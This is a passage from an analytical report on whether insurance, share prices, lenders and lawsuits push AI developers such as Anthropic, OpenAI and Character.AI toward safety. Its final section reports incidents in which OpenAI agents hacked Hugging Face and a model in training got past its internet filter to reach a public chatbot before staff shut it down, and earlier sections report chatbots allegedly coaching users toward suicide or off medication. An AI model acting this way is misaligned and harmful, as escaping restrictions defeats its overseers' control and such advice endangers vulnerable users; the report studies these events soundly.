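Investors could also provide cover through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes bonds in which investors put money into a separate legal entity and the developer pays them regular interest, which works like a premium. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors' money goes towards the losses. The bonds would reward safety only if investors demanded less interest from safer developers, and investors would find safety as hard to judge as insurers do.

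Some people in the industry want the government to pay for losses above a certain size. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare such a backstop, modelled partly on the nuclear liability pool, for AI catastrophes that private insurers can't absorb. A backstop might persuade insurers to offer more cover, as the US terrorism insurance programme did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But that programme charges only after an attack, at roughly flat rates, and Trout cites evidence that it made insurers less careful. An AI backstop on the same terms would give developers little reason to improve safety.

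### Trout's case for a narrow requirement

Trout has made the most detailed case that insurance could reduce AI risk. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a law requiring AI insurance, but did the research before joining and without the company's funding. Trout and AIUC's founders, one of whom used to work at Anthropic, make a similar case in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist).

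In the December 2025 analysis, Trout asks why companies take too little care, and whether insurers can increase that care by more than moral hazard reduces it. If companies already took the right amount of care, insurance couldn't improve on it.

Trout used to see the judgment-proof problem as the main reason AI developers take too little care, but abandoned that view because the largest developers could themselves pay the $20 billion or so that insurers might cover. In the accident model, insurance also makes little difference to the $200 billion developer, even for a $1 trillion disaster. Buying $20 billion of cover at a price that tracked its safety would raise its safety budget only from $69 million to $79 million. The developer still could not pay for most of the harm, and the insurance is too small to change that. Trout does expect insurance to help with smaller start-ups.

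Trout thinks that insurers could do more about several other problems:

- **Shared research.** An insurer that covered all the developers would save money whenever any of them had fewer accidents, so it would have more reason than any one of them to fund safety research.
- **Racing.** An insurer doesn't care which of its clients wins the market, so it can insist that all of them take the same precautions.
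- **Reputation.** A common insurer could stop careless companies from relying on the good name of careful ones.
- **Overconfidence.** Founders of young companies tend to neglect disasters they have never experienced. EU rules, by contrast, make insurers hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.
- **Short-term thinking.** Managers may leave before a rare accident happens, but they have to pay a premium this year.

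Premiums alone would do little to reduce racing between developers. Even if a developer paid a fair price for its risks, it would still weigh safety work against the customers it might lose by slowing down. Safety improvements have to come from precautions the insurer requires or research it pays for. Trout therefore expects insurance to raise the minimum level of safety, but not to bring every developer up to the ideal.

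Trout expects the most benefit from insuring catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers already push developers to fix everyday errors and insurers have started covering those without being forced to. An insurer can also cover small errors cheaply and learn from the claims, but a catastrophe might bankrupt it, so it has to study that danger beforehand. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get much more attention from insurers.

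Research on pollution insurance is consistent with this. Insurance for small, frequent pollution seems to have reduced it slightly at best, and sometimes to have increased it. Insurance for large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have made them less likely or less harmful. But AI insurers would have far fewer past accidents to study.

Trout uses two possible laws to show how much the details matter:

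| | Law that Trout expects to achieve little | Law that Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small product errors | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions for infrastructure failure or weapons of mass destruction | Allowed | Banned |
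| Pure captives | Allowed | Banned |

Under the first law, insurers would compete for clients and learn about the risk only as claims came in, while the largest developers would use their captives. Under the second, developers would need more cover than the market is likely to sell, so Trout wants the government to encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If developers refused, the government could threaten to make existing insurers create a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

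A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would return surplus premiums to its members, so they would all gain from cheap ways to prevent accidents. It could borrow engineers from the developers, who know more about frontier AI than insurers do. Barring pure captives matters because a captive answers only to the developer that owns it, whereas no single developer would control a mutual's board.

The $2 billion minimum is too small to increase safety spending much through price. It would add 1% to what the $200 billion developer stands to lose from a $1 trillion disaster, which in the accident model raises its safety budget by only about $1 million a year. The proposal therefore depends on whether the mutual would inspect its members properly and impose precautions they didn't want. Being independent of any one developer would help it deal with a single careless member, but would help much less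 if all the members wanted to release their models quickly, since they would be voting on their own rules.

Liability law would also affect how the mutual behaved. Under negligence, a new safety technique can raise the standard that courts expect of every developer, so a single insurer covering the whole industry might avoid research that would expose its other clients to lawsuits. Trout prefers strict liability for this reason, and because it leaves insurers less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

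### The lesson from cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses the history of cyber insurance to argue that insurers won't make AI much safer. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped insurers would find out which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that used them.

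The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that it did little to improve security. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires, from which they could learn whether a company encrypted its data but couldn't easily tell how well. They then set premiums mainly by revenue and industry, so better security often didn't lower them, as in the bottom row of the first table. An insurer that demanded thorough inspections also risked losing clients to less intrusive competitors.

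Insurers had trouble predicting attacks as well. An unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led them to double or triple many clients' premiums. Some of their efforts to limit claims also made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied sometimes stopped investigators from recording which defences had failed, because victims could have used the findings in court.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse with AI. Companies don't have to report many AI incidents, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. One faulty model could harm thousands of clients at once, so insurers have a reason to keep coverage limits low. In their 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, they accept that insurers could price some AI risks, such as crashes by self-driving cars. For other AI systems, they want the government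 to require incident reports, tests and audits instead of waiting for insurers to act.

Trout replies that insurers don't have to wait for accidents, because they can attack an AI system to see how it fails. This is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction. Cyber insurers have also improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, and they have largely agreed to require certain defences, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make this defence standard.

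Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers demand multi-factor authentication, but doubt that insurers know which defences work best or whether clients maintain them. Insurers of frontier AI have no equally well-understood precaution to require. Testing can show that a chatbot gives bad refunds, but it is much harder to test how often a model would help cause a catastrophe.

Trout argues that even crude premiums are useful. If the premium rises with a company's size and the number of people using its AI, the company pays more as it expands, which discourages it from expanding too fast. Trout also points out cyber insurers have priced the total risk fairly well. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out only about 32 cents in claims for every dollar of premiums. Trout attributes the later surge in losses mainly to the pandemic.

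These profits show that cyber insurers charged enough, but they are not evidence that clients became safer, because an insurer can profit from a client that is hacked every year if the premium is high enough. Crude premiums would also do little to restrain the largest AI developers. At 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

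So far, the AI insurance market looks more like the one Schwarcz and Wolff predicted, with low coverage limits and increasingly common exclusions. Trout expected this too, and argues for a market that governments would have to create. Both sides also agree that companies should have to report more about AI risks, since insurers and regulators need the information.

### No known change by a frontier developer

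Some insurers check AI systems before covering them. Hindustan Times reports that they often run simulations to estimate a system's error rate, which amounts to an informal audit. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley ask clients how they govern their use of AI. These checks apply to particular products and to businesses that use AI. There is no publicly known case of a frontier developer changing a safety practice to obtain cover.

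Developers may have made such changes privately, since insurance contracts are rarely public. But an insurer offering $300 million in coverage has little power over a company that has raised $60 billion. If the insurer demanded a month's delay before each release, the developer could turn down the policy and pay any claims itself.

Insurers might have more influence over executives. Directors' and officers' cover protects executives from personal liability. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested, so far only in a social media post, that insurers could sometimes deny this cover on the grounds that a safety problem had been reported inside the company. An executive who ignored such a report might then have to pay damages personally.

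## What share prices and lenders show

Investors could have more influence than insurers over a developer that relies on investors for money. If investors paid more for shares in careful developers, or lent to them at lower interest rates, a developer that wanted only profit would have another reason to be careful.

### How investors could reward safety

If investors expect a developer to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely and want a 10% yearly return on its shares, they will pay $100 billion for the company. Safety work that saved $1 billion a year in expected damages would raise that to $110 billion. If safety work instead made the shares less risky, so that investors accepted a 9% return, the company would be worth about $111 billion. Lenders could also reward safety by charging less interest.

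Diversified investors demand a higher return only for risks they can't reduce by owning more companies, such as a shock to every company. Someone with $100 in each of 50 companies loses only 1% of the total if a lawsuit halves the value of one company, but loses half if a shock halves the value of them all. So a diversified investor will pay less for a company that is likely to owe damages, because damages reduce profits, but won't demand a higher return for the uncertainty about which company will be sued.

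Shareholders also have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Someone who buys a share for $83 loses at most $83, whether the company causes $2 trillion of harm or $20 trillion. Share prices therefore can't reflect any harm beyond what the company can pay for.

### News about AI risk and share returns

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether investors earn extra returns for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. Software found recurring topics in them, and Shen matched 14 of these topics to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. This produced four daily measures of news coverage, which economists call factors:

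- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- socioeconomic and environmental harm

Shen then measured how much each share's price tended to move when a factor rose unexpectedly. Every month, Shen ranked the shares by this sensitivity and compared the next month's returns for the top and bottom fifths.

Only the misinformation factor reliably predicted returns. The shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, after Shen adjusted for other influences on returns, such as company size and profitability. Economists call this adjusted difference alpha.

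Shen also estimated each factor's price of risk, which is the extra return investors get for each additional unit of sensitivity to that factor. The price of misinformation risk was positive and statistically significant in all 30 versions of the calculation. It was also positive in the years before ChatGPT's release, so the recent AI boom can't fully explain it. The other three factors had no reliable price of risk.

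The 30 versions reuse much of the same data, so they provide much weaker evidence than 30 independent tests would. Before any adjustment, the difference in returns was 0.43% a month, which could easily be due to chance. Shen calculated 75 alphas for misinformation using different methods. Only 24 were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard, and none of those came from measuring sensitivity over a full year.

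The gap in sensitivity between the top and bottom fifths also shrank to about a twentieth of its original size in the month after the ranking, although the five groups stayed in the same order. This makes it hard to be confident that investors were earning a reward for that exposure.

### Misinformation or regulation

The "misinformation" factor comes from a single news topic, which mainly covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. Its peaks coincided with events such as the passage of the EU AI Act, a White House executive order on AI and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore interprets a rise in the factor as AI policy becoming clearer. On this interpretation, the sensitive shares do badly when policy becomes less clear, and investors want a higher return for taking that risk. The most sensitive companies were expanding their assets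 faster, which fits this interpretation because unclear rules are a bigger problem for a company that is investing heavily.

This interpretation is plausible but far from proven. The factor measures how much the newspaper wrote about AI policy, and a long fight over a bill can generate as many articles as its passage. Changes in the factor were also almost unrelated to changes in a widely used index of economic policy uncertainty. That index covers all economic policy, so it might miss a change in AI policy, but the comparison still doesn't support Shen's interpretation.

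*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, by another economist, Kris Shen (2025), treats the White House order as bad news for companies. Shen ranked companies by how much their managers and analysts discussed AI on conference calls. In the ten days after President Biden issued the order in October 2023, shares in the companies that discussed AI most did 1.84% worse than shares in those that discussed it least. The gap shrank when Shen left out large companies. Both economists could be right, because an order can make the rules both clearer and more expensive to follow.

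If investors do demand higher returns when AI policy is uncertain, unpredictable rules raise the cost of funding anything at affected companies, including safety. But a developer can't reduce that cost by being more careful. Only lawmakers can make policy clearer, and a clear law giving developers immunity might reduce the uncertainty as much as one making them liable.

The 2026 study also doesn't show whether share prices reflect the risk of catastrophe. None of the news topics matched the catalogue's category for AI system failures, so the study had no such factor to test. Shen had predicted that investors wouldn't yet demand a return for that risk, since most failures so far have affected particular systems and users. The study covered thousands of listed American companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which had no public shares at the time.

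### Policy uncertainty and investment in general

There is better evidence that uncertain policy makes companies invest less. *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) compared American companies' capital investment with an index based mainly on how often newspapers mentioned policy uncertainty. The data covered 10,278 companies from 1987 to 2013, according to Szudejko's 2016 digest summary of the paper. When the index doubled, quarterly investment fell by about 8.7% on average.

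The policy uncertainty index nearly tripled during the financial crisis of 2008–09. Gulen estimates that this rise may explain almost a third of the 32% fall in investment then, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The effect grew for four or five quarters and could last for eight. Recessions also reduce investment and unsettle policy, so the exact share is hard to establish. But the effect was stronger for companies whose investments were hard to reverse, as one would expect if they were waiting for policy to become clearer.

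Gulen and Ion measured investment in general, not spending on safety. A frontier developer's closest equivalent to a factory is a data centre, which is expensive and hard to put to another use. Uncertainty might therefore delay the computing power a developer needs for more dangerous models as well as its safety work, so it could raise or lower overall risk.

### How share prices react to AI failures

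Event studies measure how investors react to a piece of news by comparing a company's share return over a few days with the return expected from the wider market. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, did this for 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies' value fell on average, and small companies lost more than large ones. Inaccurate output hurt share prices most, followed by safety failures, then privacy failures and unfair treatment.

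This order suggests that investors worry most about losing customers. One of the largest reactions to an AI error is consistent with this. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in a promotional video, and *RealHarm* (2025) reports that it contributed to a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value. The mistake injured nobody, but it may have made investors doubt that Google could compete with OpenAI.

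*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much bigger effect, an average loss of 21% after AI incidents. However, it covered only five companies, so one or two very large losses could account for most of the average. Other financial companies lost 0.13% over three days, so there is little sign of a shock to the whole industry.

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined incidents from 2012 to 2022. Unlike earlier studies, it found no statistically significant loss across the market after allowing for share prices being more volatile around such events and tending to move together. Studies of AI failures could also report losses that are not statistically significant after these adjustments.

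Investors also react to progress in AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) identifies companies whose shares tended to rise when people used more AI. Around the release of a new frontier model, these companies outperformed the least exposed ones by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after standard adjustments. If investors are this keen on new models, a developer that delays one may disappoint them, even if the delay makes a later accident less likely.

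Nobody appears to have published an event study of a law or lawsuit about catastrophic AI harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) takes a step towards one by matching 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. It finds that the filings cover system failures much more often than harm to society, and suggests that companies add a missing risk only when someone can hold them to account for it. It leaves the link between these incidents and share prices to future research. If investors rely on these filings, they may also overlook harm to society.

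### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which gave a frontier developer a public price that changes every day. It sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and later sales to the banks running the offering raised the total to $93.5 billion. It also raised $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The price moved a long way in the first few days:

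| Date in November 2026 | Price per share |
|---|---|
| 10 November, planned range | $70–78 |
| 18 November, offer price | $83 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 |
| 24 November, close | $81.90 |

Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available in Anthropic's IPO, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record* reports that more than half of the institutions that bid received no shares. These figures probably overstate demand, since investors who expect to get only part of an order often ask for more than they want.

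*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing mentioned catastrophic and existential risks, and that a coalition of advocacy groups was suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Investors still paid more than the planned range for its shares. They may have thought the lawsuit would fail, or that Anthropic's growth was worth the risk.

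The share price would be much the same even if investors took the lawsuit seriously. At the offer price, a 1% chance of the lawsuit wiping out the company would reduce the value of a share by 83 cents. By comparison, the price fell by more than $14 between the first trade and the close on the first day.

Analysts' estimates of the shares' value also differed by far more than 83 cents. PitchBook's was $79 and Morningstar's was $92, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

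The high valuation does strengthen the incentive to take care. At the offer price, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, slightly more than the trillion-dollar harm in the accident model. In that model, a developer worth this much has the full incentive, provided it is certain to be liable.

### The autumn sell-off

Shares in AI companies were already falling when Anthropic listed. The Nasdaq had lost more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Janice Quek, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told the station that investors feared an AI bubble and doubted the industry's financing and returns. The National also mentions high valuations, rising infrastructure costs and Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia.

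The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* gives similar reasons for Anthropic's fall. Investors worried about data-centre costs, higher interest rates, share sales by insiders and cheaper rival models that anyone can download. When Nvidia brought Huang back on 23 November, AI shares generally rallied, but Anthropic's kept falling.

None of these explanations involves safety or lawsuits. But explanations in the press are informed guesses, and fears about regulation can look like fears about returns. For example, if investors expected a serious accident to lead to limits on data centres, they would also expect data centres to earn less. The sell-off therefore doesn't show that investors were ignoring safety, but it isn't good evidence that they were punishing unsafe developers either.

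Private valuations are even harder to interpret, because they can go months without changing. Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, and its public offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to staff. Between the two, OpenAI paused training and Florida asked a court to restrict OpenAI's work. Anthropic might have gained from its rival's troubles or lost from the damage to the industry. But its revenue also grew by 47% in the third quarter, which could easily have hidden either effect.

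Traders on prediction markets did react to news about that growth. When Anthropic first reported its third-quarter revenue in October, they lowered its implied value by about 4%, according to thezvi, because revenue was growing more slowly than before. At a value of $1.5 trillion, that is $60 billion, or 120 years of safety computing at Anthropic's estimated rate of $500 million a year. A manager who wanted to please investors would have learned to keep revenue growing.

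### What lenders charge Anthropic

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to be cautious. They also have a lot of influence, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

Kroll Bond Rating Agency rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one step below investment grade, the level at which many pension funds and insurers are willing to lend. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reports that Kroll had only limited financial information, such as revenue, adjusted profit and internal forecasts. Morningstar DBRS rated debt in a later deal BB, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*. The three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not published ratings by late November, but bond-fund managers expected similar ratings from them.

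Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) attributes these expectations mainly to Anthropic's spending commitments. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* also cites the company's recent losses and reliance on a single line of business. Neither article reports that the managers were worried about dangerous models.

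Interest rates give a rough idea of how much the risk of a catastrophe could matter to lenders. In a $35 billion deal to buy chips for Anthropic, lenders who relied on Anthropic's payments got 8.5% interest, while those with a guarantee from the chipmaker Broadcom got 5.75%. If lenders expected to recover nothing after a default, the difference would compensate them for a yearly default risk of about 2.5% from all causes, including slow sales. A 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that wiped out the debt would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate.

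A later deal included $18 billion of debt that depended on Anthropic's payments. If Anthropic halved a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and lenders lowered their interest rate to match, the company would save about $9 million a year on that debt. In the accident model, halving the risk costs $69 million. The same reduction would save shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion an average of $750 million a year. But investors would reward the company only if they could tell that it had reduced the risk.

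Broadcom's guarantees also give many lenders less reason to monitor Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed more than $42 billion of the $63 billion in the later deal, so the lenders who provided that money mainly need Broadcom to stay solvent. Broadcom has a reason to monitor Anthropic in their place, but it would also lose chip sales if Anthropic slowed down.

The interest rate on Anthropic's credit line, which lets it borrow up to $15 billion from a group of banks, depends on its credit rating. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that the rate is half a percentage point lower with an A rating than with the lowest investment-grade rating. That difference would save Anthropic $75 million a year if it borrowed the full $15 billion. The banks will also give up their claim on Anthropic's collateral if two of the three largest rating agencies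 rate the company investment grade.

These terms reward Anthropic for looking able to repay its debts. That could help safety if it led Anthropic to take on fewer of the fixed payments that make delays hard to afford, but it could harm safety if Anthropic released models faster to raise revenue and improve its rating. The reported terms don't require Anthropic to test models or delay releases.

### What investors have asked for

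Some analysts treat unsafe AI as a financial risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook said a model acting out of control could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of customers' trust. Rolfes wanted investors to check what Anthropic disclosed about safety incidents, testing and monitoring.

But Rolfes also told them to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow releases or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models. Rolfes said that lasting revenue, higher profit margins, loyal users and cash left over after paying for computing would justify a $2 trillion valuation. An investor following this advice might value Anthropic more highly for avoiding an embarrassing incident but less highly for holding back a profitable model.

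No lender, credit rater or shareholder group is publicly known to have made its support for Anthropic's offering conditional on a safety measure. New shareholders would also struggle to impose one later, because the founders and the company's trust can outvote them. Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 13%, but thezvi notes that they receive non-voting shares.

Those two companies may still have a reason to care about safety across the industry, since both also develop AI. Suppose an accident at Google halved the $1.1 trillion value of Anthropic's existing shares. Google would lose about $72 billion on its stake, in addition to its own losses from the accident. A developer that owns part of a rival therefore bears some of the harm its accidents do to that rival. An index fund that owns shares in many AI companies has a similar interest in preventing accidents that damage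 them all, but it doesn't run any of them.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make sure its models were safe and would not give in to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He had already called for slower AI development in September, so investors knew his views when they ordered shares. They may have believed that safety would be profitable, or doubted that Anthropic would slow down on its own. Anthropic also keeps the money they invested even if its share price falls. Even before the offering, its cash and short-term investments were almost twice the $69.8 billion in commitments due over the following year, so it could afford to disappoint shareholders for some time if its founders chose to delay a model.

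## What developers did after lawsuits, incidents and new rules

Shareholders and lenders have asked little of Anthropic on safety. Bereaved families, state attorneys general and federal agencies have asked much more of several developers, which have often changed something soon afterwards. If a lawsuit caused a change, the change should match what the plaintiffs wanted, and the company they sued should have done more than its competitors. Internal emails would be better evidence of why a company acted, but they rarely become public unless a case gets far in court.

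### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI runs an app for chatting with fictional characters. It isn't a frontier developer, but it was the first chatbot company to face a series of lawsuits over harm to children. The first concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after sexualised conversations with one of its chatbots. The main events were:

- In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google.
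- In December 2024, days after two Texas families also sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.
- In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and treated the app as a product.
- In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they protected children.
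- On 28 October 2025, a group of US senators proposed banning AI companions for minors.
- On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, as Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported.
- In January 2026, the defendants settled with Garcia and four other families.

The ban was a serious step for Character.AI, whose product is conversation with chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that it was due to take full effect by 25 November, with limits on chat time until then. The ban addressed the harm the families were suing over, and the company said it went further than its competitors. This is consistent with lawsuits having prompted the ban, since Character.AI faced more of these suits than its rivals did at the time.

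But the senators' bill, announced only a day earlier, would have forced much the same change. Character.AI must have been planning its ban before then, though it may have known that the bill was coming. A company that cared only about profit would have added the two threats together, so the ban may not have had a single cause. Internal documents comparing the cost of the lawsuits with the cost of losing teenage users would help explain the decision, but they are less likely to become public because the settlement means there will be no trial. ABC 17 News reported that the settlement's terms weren't immediately available either.

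Google's part in the settlement matters more for frontier developers. Google had rehired both Character.AI founders in 2024 and licensed some of the start-up's technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The families' lawyers argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology while at Google. Nobody admitted liability, but the case suggests that a large developer can't count on a small company to bear all the legal risk of a product the developer is closely connected to.

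The families' lawyers also worried about how the company would enforce the ban, and about young users who had come to depend on the chatbots and would suddenly lose them. Companies can often reduce liability fastest by cutting off a group of customers, but this isn't always safest for those customers.

### ChatGPT and teenagers

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, saying ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI said in a post that day that it would soon introduce parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September.

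OpenAI launched its parental controls five weeks after the Raines sued, which is fast, but it can't have conceived and planned them in the hours after the suit. The lawsuit might have brought the launch forward, but so might a letter that 44 attorneys general sent to AI companies the day before the suit, or the FTC's inquiry in September. Meta wasn't a defendant in either the Garcia or the Raine case, yet it announced parental controls for its own AI characters that October. This suggests that pressure on the whole industry mattered more than any one lawsuit. A better test would be whether OpenAI's engineers started work on the controls before its lawyers first heard from the Raines.

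OpenAI has added protections while denying that it is liable. It denied that its products were responsible for Adam Raine's death, according to Nolan. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Adding protections is consistent with denying liability, because under negligence even a company that expects to win benefits from being able to show a jury what precautions it took.

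Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their demands include penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and changes to how ChatGPT treats young people, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). In response, OpenAI's spokesman pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections "that exist today", according to McLaughlin (2026), in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*. The states' suits can't have caused protections that were already in place. OpenAI also published a post on ChatGPT for teenagers in August, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI* mentions. Florida had sued in June, so its suit could have contributed to that post.

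The sums at stake may be large enough to influence even a very rich company. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If it lost them all and paid $20 million in each, the total would be $660 million. Lawsuits by states could cost it far more. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that Florida and New Mexico rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child-safety claims. That sum is 12 times what Anthropic paid authors. Meta's social networks have had many more young users than ChatGPT, and for much longer, so the figure is only a rough guide to what OpenAI might pay. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public (Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026)), which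 gives it another reason to reduce these claims quickly.

It is harder to tell whether the new protections work. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI launched parental controls. His parents say that 23 days earlier he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life and that OpenAI alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI's parental alerts are available only to families that have linked a parent's account to the child's. A company can reduce its legal risk by offering a control even if few parents turn it on. It would be useful to know how many teenagers have linked accounts and how often an alert has led to help.

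Another death shows that a change made soon after an incident is not necessarily a response to it. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026 after ChatGPT had allegedly coached her to stop taking her medication. OpenAI withdrew the model she had used, GPT-4o, from its consumer app the next day. Nobody found her until 14 February, and her parents sued later, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* recounts.

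Governments can also get developers to change their policies without suing. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, the year before, OpenAI had flagged the account of the suspect in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but hadn't told the police. Canadian regulators called for changes, and OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). This is better evidence of government influence than most of the lawsuits provide, because the change closely matched the complaint and applied to the country that had complained, though bad publicity would have pushed OpenAI the same way.

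### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's decisions to stop training are the most expensive-looking safety measures in the record, and they overlapped with Florida's lawsuit:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| July | OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face, and OpenAI halts some internal work with its strongest models |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its Astra model may have critical hacking abilities, and slows its release |
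| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| Mid-September | A federal judge sends Florida's suit back to state court |
| 20 September | A model in training gets past its internet restrictions and reaches a public chatbot |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses incidents on federal websites and, hours later, a second pause |
| 28 September | Florida asks the court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models |
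| Same week | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 23 October | OpenAI says it has resumed, with no live internet access for its frontier models in training |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI staff told a security conference that week that they were slowing testing while they upgraded security.

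The new safeguards had a continuing cost. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which adds $20 million for every $100 million spent on computing for that work, though the company says the proportion varies a lot. Developers have published figures for few other safety costs.

In June, Florida sued OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to children and the public while hiding its dangers. OpenAI responded to the summer's incidents by isolating its models from the internet and watching them more closely. These measures have little to do with Florida's complaint and would not help a lonely teenager using ChatGPT.

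The September measures also match the incident better than they match the lawsuit. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The model had found a gap in the filter, so OpenAI closed it and tested the system again. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the breach, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff took about two and a half hours to shut it down. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes the remedy, a central system that can stop a job within 35 seconds of an instruction.

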